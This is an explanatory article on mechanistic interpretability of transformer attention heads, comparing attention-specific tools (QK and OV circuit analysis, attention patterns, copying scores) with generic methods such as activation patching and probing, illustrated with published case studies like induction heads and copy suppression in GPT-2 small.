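# What attention-specific analysis reveals that generic interpretability methods miss

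## How attention moves information, and what counts as a generic method

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of it concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Their attention layers carry information from one word of a text to another, and researchers have built tools that exploit the internal structure of those layers. Researchers also use tools that would run with little change on almost any network. They swap one internal value for another and watch the output, or train a small classifier on the internal values. How much the attention-specific tools add depends on what attention computes and on what people mean by a generic tool.

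### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

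A standard transformer has two kinds of layers: multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position on its own, and attention layers, which move information between positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction. If the prediction at the last position depends on a word ten positions back, some attention layer must have carried information forward from that word, because there is no other route between positions.

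Since layers only add to the residual stream, its value at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have written. A late layer can therefore read what a very early one wrote, but all layers share the stream's limited number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

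### What one head computes

Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$ (query), $W_K$ (key), $W_V$ (value) and $W_O$ (output). Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the match between query and key gives the attention score:

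$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query vector, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. A model that predicts the next token may use only the current position and earlier ones, so the softmax runs over those:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

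The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, the first receives about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. The positions compete: one of them can lose weight merely because the score of another has risen. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

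Two matrix products now carry the whole computation. $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it writes once it attends there. Researchers speak of the QK circuit and the OV circuit. No sensible implementation multiplies the matrices out in this way, since that would be very inefficient, but the result is mathematically the same. Elhage and colleagues defend the separation with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, so the whole of the non-linearity sat in the choice of where to attend. (They leave out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, which they regard as minor complications.)

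One more piece of algebra matters for what follows. The original description of the transformer stacks the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix, which makes the layer look like a single block. Cut that matrix into one slice per head, however, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\left[W_O^1,\; W_O^2,\; \dots\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

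The layer therefore adds a separate contribution from each head to the residual stream. This decomposition is exact, so researchers can credit an effect to a single head. But a head may not be a sensible unit of meaning. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that one head can serve several unrelated purposes, much as a single neuron can.

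### Patching and probing

Activation patching replaces an internal activation, one of the vectors a network computes while producing its answer, with the value it took on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried some information about the landmark. Repeating the swap across layers shows where the model carries this information. The results depend on how the two prompts differ. If the saved activations came from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the swaps would show where the model carries the prompt's language, but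 not where it carries the landmark.

The swap can go in two directions. Denoising copies activations from a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, into a corrupted one, and tests which activations are enough to restore it. Noising does the reverse and tests which activations the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results can differ with a made-up circuit in which a first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and predicts "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing.

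A null result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as evidence that the relevant information lay elsewhere. In the Nobel circuit, that inference would wrongly rule out the head.

Probing trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from activations collected over many texts, without intervening on the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from one of its intermediate layers. High accuracy shows that a classifier can recover parts of speech from that layer, but not whether the model uses them to judge sentiment. Even the first conclusion needs a control, because a flexible probe can memorise its training data. Belinkov describes a test by Hewitt and Liang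 in which the probe also has to fit random labels. Non-linear probes tended to do almost as well on those as on the real ones.

### Three degrees of generality

Both techniques work on any vector, which is why people consider them generic. But someone has to choose the vector, and that choice can implicitly rely on a good deal of knowledge about attention.

The most general methods analyze the output of a whole layer or the full residual stream at one position, and need no knowledge of heads, queries, keys or values. They include most probes and the patching experiment in *PatchLens*, which swaps the activation at one layer and position. These methods can still detect movement. Suppose a patching sweep finds that the identity of the landmark matters at the position of "Colosseum" in early layers and at the last position in later ones. The information has clearly moved, and the sweep shows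 roughly at what depth. It does not show whether one head or ten moved the information, because each patched vector contains the summed output of every layer before it.

Head-level methods patch the output of one attention head at a time. In GPT-2 small, this gives 144 candidates to patch at each position, compared with 12 when patching whole attention layers. Heads can be patched separately only because the layer's output can be written as a sum of head outputs, so head-level patching already involves one step of attention-specific analysis.

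The finest of the three degrees is to patch queries, keys and values separately, which requires knowing that attention heads have these components and gives 432 candidates per position in the same model. Changing a query or key alters where the head attends, while changing a value alters what it passes on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. They first found the heads that affected the output directly, then the earlier heads that influenced those heads' queries, using path patching, a variant that confines the effect to a chosen route.

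In published work on circuits (the sub-networks responsible for a behaviour), "patching" often means patching attention heads or their separate query, key and value activations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the nodes of a circuit as typically "submodules or attention heads", and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the benchmark's circuits as graphs over heads and MLPs. A second track of the benchmark looks for concepts inside hidden vectors and mostly uses the residual stream, but for the name-completion task its baselines examine only the heads that Wang and colleagues had already found. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose between whole heads and separate query, key and value activations.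 Probing can also be attention-specific, since Belinkov's definition allows a probe to read attention weights. A comparison between "attention analysis" and "patching" therefore means little unless it states which units were patched, because a supposedly generic method that patches heads or queries already includes much of the attention analysis.

Many current models complicate the finer degrees because they use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads per layer but only 4 key-value heads (Venkatesh 2026, *Architecture, Not Scale*). Each value vector feeds seven heads, so patching it affects all seven, and the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Each head still has its own queries and its own slice of the output matrix.

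### Four questions about a component

The formulas leave four questions open about any head: which component matters for the behaviour, where the head's information comes from, what the head writes, and why it attended there rather than elsewhere.

In the Nobel circuit, the first-layer head matters, its information comes from "Nobel", it writes a copy of that word's embedding, and it attends there because "Nobel" is one position back. In a real model, each of these answers takes separate work. Head-level patching helps show whether a head matters, and the attention pattern suggests where its information comes from. To find out what the head writes, researchers study the OV circuit, for instance with copying scores, which measure how reliably a head promotes the token it attends to. Why the head attends where it does depends on the QK circuit, and this question has proved the hardest to build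 tools for. The abstract of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 ICML paper, still describes a lack of such tools. That paper and Kamath and colleagues both break attention scores down into contributions from query-side and key-side features.

Query patching alone can fail to settle the fourth question, as the Nobel circuit shows. Suppose a researcher takes the head's query at "Peace" from a corrupted prompt, in which random words occupy the same two positions, and patches it in. Nothing changes, because the head attends by position and the positions are the same. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the query is irrelevant. In a model that stores position in its embeddings, a query from a prompt with shifted positions would expose the dependence, but only a researcher who already suspected position would think to build that prompt.

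### Locating, explaining and thinking of the hypothesis

Showing that a behaviour depends on a component locates the component but does not explain what function it performs. Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow that makes this distinction clear. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide on the units, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the removal, but people still choose the units beforehand and interpret the remaining ones afterwards. Attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, makes the search much faster but still leaves the interpretation to people.

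Someone must think of an explanation before it can be tested. Patching can test the claim that a head copies names, but a patching sweep returns effect sizes, which don't describe what the head does. Heimersheim and Nanda do use sweeps to generate hypotheses, in what they call exploratory mode, and well-chosen corrupted prompts can narrow the possibilities considerably. Probes help less with this, because the researcher must choose a property before training the probe. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly group probing with methods that start from a concept and look for components that match it.

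In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how hard the inventive step is. They gave AI agents 84 small circuits, with 163 components in all, and had the agents work out what each component does. The circuits came from small transformers that other researchers had trained to match known programs, so both the circuits and the correct answers were known from the start. The agents inspected each component's attention patterns and activations, proposed a hypothesis, then tested it with patching and related interventions. The best agent assigned the right one of five broad role labels to 79% of the components. Agents did worse at describing the components in writing, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and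 failures arose more often in testing, through incomplete plans or code that did not run.

That result counts against the view that having the idea is always the bottleneck, but the cases were easy. The circuits implement short programs such as counting and sorting, they average about two components each, and 120 of the 163 components are MLPs, which do not attend to anything. Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit for mental arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, and one agent explained 8 of its 10 components correctly. But other researchers had published that circuit in 2025, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be recalling the literature on such circuits.

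## Reading attention patterns

The attention pattern is the easiest evidence to obtain about where a head's information comes from. The model already computes the attention weights when it runs on a text, so a researcher doesn't need a second prompt or a metric to get them, but interpreting them is harder.

### The grid and its common shapes

For one head and one text, the pattern is a square grid. Each row stands for a query position, each column for a key position, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight $A_{ij}$. The cells above the diagonal stay empty because they would stand for later tokens. Here is an invented head on a three-word text, with the marker that many models place before the first word:

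| Query | Start marker | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1.00 | | | |
| The | 0.95 | 0.05 | | |
| cat | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| sat | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

At "sat", the head puts 70% of its weight on the start marker and 24% on "cat". The head may link verbs to their subjects, but one sentence is far too little evidence to tell.

For longer texts, researchers plot the grid as an image, and a few shapes recur. A line just below the diagonal means that every position attends to the one before it. A dark first column means that most positions attend to the first token. Stripes parallel to the diagonal but further from it appear when a text repeats itself. They come from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If a block of 20 tokens occurs twice in a row, an induction head attends 19 positions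 back throughout the second copy. Elhage and colleagues point out such stripes in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Because one famous paragraph is weak evidence, they also ran the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where familiar phrases could not help the model.

Large models have thousands of heads, so researchers use summary scores to decide which grids to look at. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's tool of the same name for exploring heads, defines an induction score as the average weight a head gives to pairs of positions that fit literal repetition. The public code, *headvis*, also computes a previous-token score and the entropy of the pattern, which is low when each row concentrates on a few positions. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for more than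 36,000 heads in 37 models. They found an induction head in the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B by sorting its 192 heads by induction score, then looked at that head's pattern on a text that keeps repeating the name of a beetle species.

A score detects only the behavior its formula describes. Luger and colleagues found heads that perform a looser kind of induction, matching rhymes or translations. The induction score does not detect these heads because it compares only tokens.

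### Resting positions

In the invented grid, the start marker gets most of the weight in every row, and real heads often behave this way. The weights in each row must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Many heads therefore have a default position, often called an attention sink. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied, for example, attend to the first token when they find no earlier occurrence of the current one.

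The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that attention therefore never brings information from other tokens into the first token's vector. The value vector at that position also tends to be short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared its length with that of typical value vectors in the same head, across five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, and found median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30.

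Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector, $A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$. The resulting value-weighted pattern shows how large a vector the head moves from each position. For the row "sat", with made-up lengths of 0.1 for the start marker and 2.0 for the words, the correction gives:

| Key | Weight | Length of value vector | Product | Share of total |
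|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 10% |
| The | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 12% |
| cat | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 72% |
| sat | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 6% |

The start marker has almost three times the weight of "cat", but the value vector of "cat" is about seven times as long. Multiplying each token's weight by the length of its value vector and adding the products gives 0.67, the greatest length the averaged value vector can have. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same bound to argue that a head attending mostly to tokens with short value vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

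The weight on the start marker still matters, because it takes weight away from the words. Number the first position 0 and treat its value vector as zero. For every later position, the head's output then becomes

$$h(x)_i \approx (1 - A_{i0})\; W_O \sum_{j=1}^{i} \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i0}}\, v_j$$

The sum is an average over the remaining tokens, with their weights rescaled to add up to one. The factor in front shrinks that average, so *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) interprets the factor as a gate on the head's output. In the example, the gate is 0.30. Without the start marker, the weight on "cat" would rise from 0.24 to 0.80, even though nothing about "cat" had changed.

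Value-weighting also misses some effects. The output matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and two long contributions can partly cancel. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the short value vectors at the first token point slightly against the other value vectors, with a median cosine similarity between −0.1 and −0.2, so they are not just noise around zero.

A resting position can also carry information. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. Several heads compute this count together. Each head rests on the newline token for some number of tokens after a line break, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it rests, it writes a rough estimate of the count, so dismissing the newline as a default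 position would miss part of the calculation.

### The objection that attention is not explanation

Critics have long objected to reading attention weights as importance, because a large weight on a token does not show that the token matters for the output. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which cites the main papers of that debate from 2019 onwards, still calls the robustness of such readings doubtful. Value-weighting removes one source of error, and Elhage and colleagues' framework accounts for others by working out when the naive reading fails in models made only of attention layers. A head that acts in isolation can be read at face value. The naive reading can fail under composition, when a later head uses an earlier head's output as part of its query, key or value. If the output feeds a value, the later head may pass on information that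 originated somewhere other than the token it attends to. If it feeds a query or key, the earlier head helps decide where the later one attends, which the earlier head's own pattern does not show. Induction heads, for example, depend on a head in a previous layer that attends one token back. The induction head's pattern is informative by itself, but a reader who saw only the earlier head's pattern would misunderstand its role. A large weight is therefore not enough to infer that a token is important, but the pattern is still an exact record of which positions a head read from and in what proportions.

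### A head with three behaviours

Even a correct reading of a head's attention pattern holds only for the texts someone has looked at. Luger and colleagues show this with a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which previous work on line breaking had labelled a line-width head. On fixed-width text, the head attends from each newline to the previous one and computes the width of the line between them, using counting heads in the layer before.

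HeadVis displays a head's patterns on texts from a broad dataset, sorted by how strongly the head attends. For this head, the examples showed two further behaviours. Claude's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, for instance from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". Together with the newline behaviour, these cover most of the examples Luger and colleagues browsed.

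Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar vectors inside the head, so three kinds of token pair may reflect fewer than three behaviours. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. They selected the pairs of positions with the longest output vectors and projected the head's queries, keys and outputs separately. The behaviours formed distinct clusters in all three projections. PCA can pick up variation that has no effect on the attention score, so they treat it as a source of hypotheses. But combined with the token patterns, the clusters made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours. They have not yet tried the more direct test of splitting the head into three and checking that these reproduce the original.

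Luger and colleagues examined how the head handles years in individual examples, using QK attributions, which are Kamath and colleagues' breakdown of attention scores by feature (a direction in activation space with a describable meaning). The attributions paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which fitted the idea that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers inserted one year after another into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

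Finding this limit took a sweep of inputs, which requires no theory of attention. The patterns and attributions had not revealed it because each describes what the head did on a given example, and an example containing 1776 doesn't show what it does with 1990. Attention-specific knowledge still helped in designing the sweep. The patterns were the reason to vary the year, and the attention weight between the two halves of the year was the quantity to measure.

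### A head whose patterns explain little

Attention patterns helped much less with what Luger and colleagues call the answer selection head. Kamath and colleagues had encountered this head on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. There, a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question interacts with a key feature for "correct answer", and the head copies the label of the option it attends to.

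None of the texts on which this head attends most strongly was a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising because such questions are a small part of ordinary text and a whole head is unlikely to be devoted to them. But the attention patterns on those texts gave "only a vague sense" of what the head does, which Luger and colleagues consider typical of heads in the middle layers. PCA did not help either, since the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

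Luger and colleagues made progress only after they turned to features. The attributions followed the same template in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. Features at the key marked some content as relevant, and features at the query indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The head then copied whatever was stored at the attended token.

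The features differed completely from one example to the next, so the head might still have many separate behaviours with a similar form. To test this, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that were close to it after the same multiplication. They found features for relevant content in other settings. These features were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream but close together after the multiplication. The same calculation for a year feature in the line-width head returned only features about years.

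Their best guess is that the answer selection head has one general behaviour, which is to help the model repeat earlier context by identifying what the model is about to mention. They "aren't fully convinced". They examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to check against every text in the dataset.

### What patching on the original task would have shown

If a researcher had patched heads on line-breaking prompts and measured the probability of a newline, the results would probably have correctly shown that the line-width head has an effect. They would not have revealed the head's year behaviour, because neither the prompts nor the metric involved years. Similarly, patching on multiple-choice questions would have shown that the answer selection head affects the chosen letter, but would have given no reason to suspect a broader function.

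Labelling heads from a single task can lead to the same mistake. Kamath and colleagues name heads for their role on the prompt under study, but say they generally don't expect that role to be the only one. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* criticises the wider practice of finding heads through ablation (removing a component and measuring how much performance drops) on selected tasks and naming them accordingly. It argues that the resulting catalogue of discrete types hides how heads relate to one another.

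In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour using only two generic methods, patching and probing, and "this turned out poorly". They had not known to separate the width of the line from the number of characters so far, or expected the width to be represented only at newline tokens. They had also begun with probes for a single straight direction, whereas the model represents the count along a curve. One such probe predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 but still gave the wrong picture of how the model stores it. They made progress once they used sparse features, which were found without supervision, so the failure shows the risk of choosing hypotheses in advance more than the merits of attention patterns.

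Attention patterns did contribute later in the same study. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the counting heads on a wider range of text and noticed that heads which normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. Git diffs, which list changes to code, use "@@" as a delimiter, and a line count might sensibly start from it there. Patching the original prompts would have given the researchers no reason to try "@@", but after seeing this pattern they inserted it into an ordinary line-breaking prompt, where it drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, only a few had a comparably large effect, and most of those were related to code.

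Still, a generic method can expose several behaviours if researchers apply it to varied text. *Successor Heads* (2023) examined a head known for incrementing, as in going from "first" to "second", by collecting the passages where the head's effect on the output mattered most for predicting the next token. In some of these passages, the head promoted acronyms or copied earlier tokens instead. Finding them didn't require reading attention patterns. The narrow set of prompts is therefore a larger part of the problem than patching itself.

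Many attention heads appear to have several behaviours. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related, which suggests that about 90% of the model's heads do at least two things. The estimate depends on human judgement of what counts as related, and a broader description might cover features that look separate, as may be the case for the answer selection head. Once the researchers knew which two tasks to test, they used ablation to confirm that one head had two roles. They built a dataset for each task, removed each head in layer 10 in turn, and found that removing the same head did the most damage on both.

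A head can combine several behaviours more easily than a neuron can, because it writes in many dimensions and can give each behaviour its own direction. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A behaviour can also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which breaks attention layers down into smaller learned units, reports that about 25% of those units extend over more than one head. Luger and colleagues suspect that behaviours are spread this way but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Some of the learned units could also be artefacts of the decomposition. When a behaviour is spread over several heads, the pattern of any one head shows only part of the behaviour, and patching that head alone measures only part of the effect.

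## What a head writes when it attends (the OV circuit)

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but two heads with identical patterns can write different things. In a small enough model, a researcher can turn a head's value and output weights into a table showing how attending to each token affects the prediction of every possible next token.

### From a source token to the logits

Take a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ (a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere), $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. The stream at position $i$ starts as $W_E t_i$ and the heads add their outputs to it. Multiplying by $W_U$ gives

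$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right) t_j$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture little more than which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". All information from earlier tokens passes through the matrices in brackets, one for each head. Each one, called an expanded OV matrix, has a column for every source token and a row for every output token. The entry for source $s$ and output $o$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of $o$ when it puts all its attention on $s$. This amount scales in proportion to the attention weight, so an entry of 2 with a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of that token against an unaffected one by about 2.7.

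A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives the matrix 2.5 billion entries. They are far from independent, because every source token passes through a value vector of perhaps 64 numbers. Still, Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is fully understood but nobody can hold all of it in mind.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

Combining this matrix with the QK circuit gives rules that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each one links a source token, the current token that attends back to it, and a next token whose logit the head changes. They found many by searching for large entries. In one, "K" attends to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Another arises because tokenizers may store "Ralph" as one token after a space but otherwise split it into "R" and "alph". The head attends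 from "R" back to the whole name and raises the logit of "alph".

A head stores these rules in two factors. The QK circuit relates the current token to the source, and the OV circuit relates the source to the next token, but nothing in the head depends on all three tokens at once. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". With invented entries of 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay", the head contributes:

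| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The current token changes only the attention weight, so "mind" gains a third more than "bay" in both rows. The head cannot support the two correct phrases without also supporting "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Other parts of the model can reduce the error. For instance, the direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not the text contains "keep".

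Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models, though they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting. They did not measure how much the errors worsen the model's predictions, or whether larger models make them too.

A researcher studying this head by patching would probably write a prompt like "keep it in" and measure the logit of "mind". Hardly anyone would measure "bay". Someone who removed the head and listed every logit that changed would see "bay", so a generic method can expose the error on that prompt. Reading the weights reveals the error without a prompt and also shows why it comes with the correct rule.

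In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to GPT-2 small, using features instead of single tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, on the output of every head, then used the head's weights to find pairs of query and key features that should activate each output feature. About 100 such rules described a majority of the features well. They also looked for absence rules, in which a distractor draws attention and lowers the output feature's activation. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. They report absence rules for over a quarter of features even in the first layer. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which are unlikely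 to show what keeps it inactive.

### Detecting copying

Many of the large entries lie on the diagonal of the expanded OV matrix, where the source and output are the same token. A head with such entries copies, meaning that attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise this copying in a single number. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For an expanded OV matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens, such as a set of plural words or one word in several capitalisations, raises the logits of that same combination.

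A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. One score divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all are positive and about 0 for a random matrix. Computing it doesn't require building the full matrix of 2.5 billion entries, because the non-zero eigenvalues of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which for a typical head is a 64-by-64 matrix.

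By the eigenvalue measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and reading through the expanded weights supported this. But Elhage and colleagues do not treat positive eigenvalues as proof. Eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another, and then a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues while some tokens lower their own logits. A made-up vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show it:

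$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1, the maximum. But attending to the second token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the first token's logit by 3. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that, averaged over all tokens, attending to a token raises its own logit.

It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than copying individual tokens. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. For the one-layer heads, other measures of copying, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, gave similar results. Researchers have since used related copying scores on induction heads and name-mover heads.

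### What the logit lens and patching return

The closest generic technique is the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favours. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes its use on both the residual stream and the outputs of single heads. Applied to a head's output at position $i$, it computes

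$$W_U\, h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}\, x_j$$

This is almost the same product as before, but with the actual residual stream $x_j$ in place of the bare embedding $W_E t_j$. On "keep it in", the lens would show the head promoting "mind" and "bay". It would not show what the head does with the other 49,999 possible source tokens, which the expanded matrix does show. Patching the whole layer would reveal still less, because it does not separate the heads.

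The lens has an advantage over the expanded matrix because it uses the vectors the model actually had, including whatever earlier layers wrote at each position, while the matrix assumes that a position holds only its own token. Researchers could also recover much of the rule by running the lens on thousands of prompts and looking for regularities, but only for the source tokens that occur in those prompts.

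### From "negative name mover" to copy suppression

Head L10H7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) is the best-documented case of a head with a task-specific label that turned out to follow a general rule. Wang and colleagues found that it lowers the logit of the correct name when the model has to choose between two names, and they called it a negative name mover. This left it unclear why training would produce such a head.

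McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that the head has one main role in ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". The correct name in Wang and colleagues' sentences fits this description, because it appears earlier in the text and earlier heads predict it.

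The weights support this for nearly the whole vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues computed the expanded OV matrix after passing each embedding through the model's first MLP layer. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

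To estimate how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers, they removed everything else. They kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and took as the baseline the divergence after replacing the head's direct effect with its average:

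$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{rule kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%, so more of the unexplained behaviour lies in what the head writes than in which tokens it reads. The measure covers the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when suppression occurs or how strong it is.

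Generic methods provided much of the evidence here. McDougall and colleagues also removed the head on a broad sample of web text and looked at the completions where this hurt most. They sampled some of these completions and found that 80% fitted copy suppression, using criteria based on the logit lens and the head's attention. Ablation on varied text can therefore suggest the rule, much as it revealed the successor head's several behaviours. The weights show that the rule extends to almost every token, including those that rarely appear in samples.

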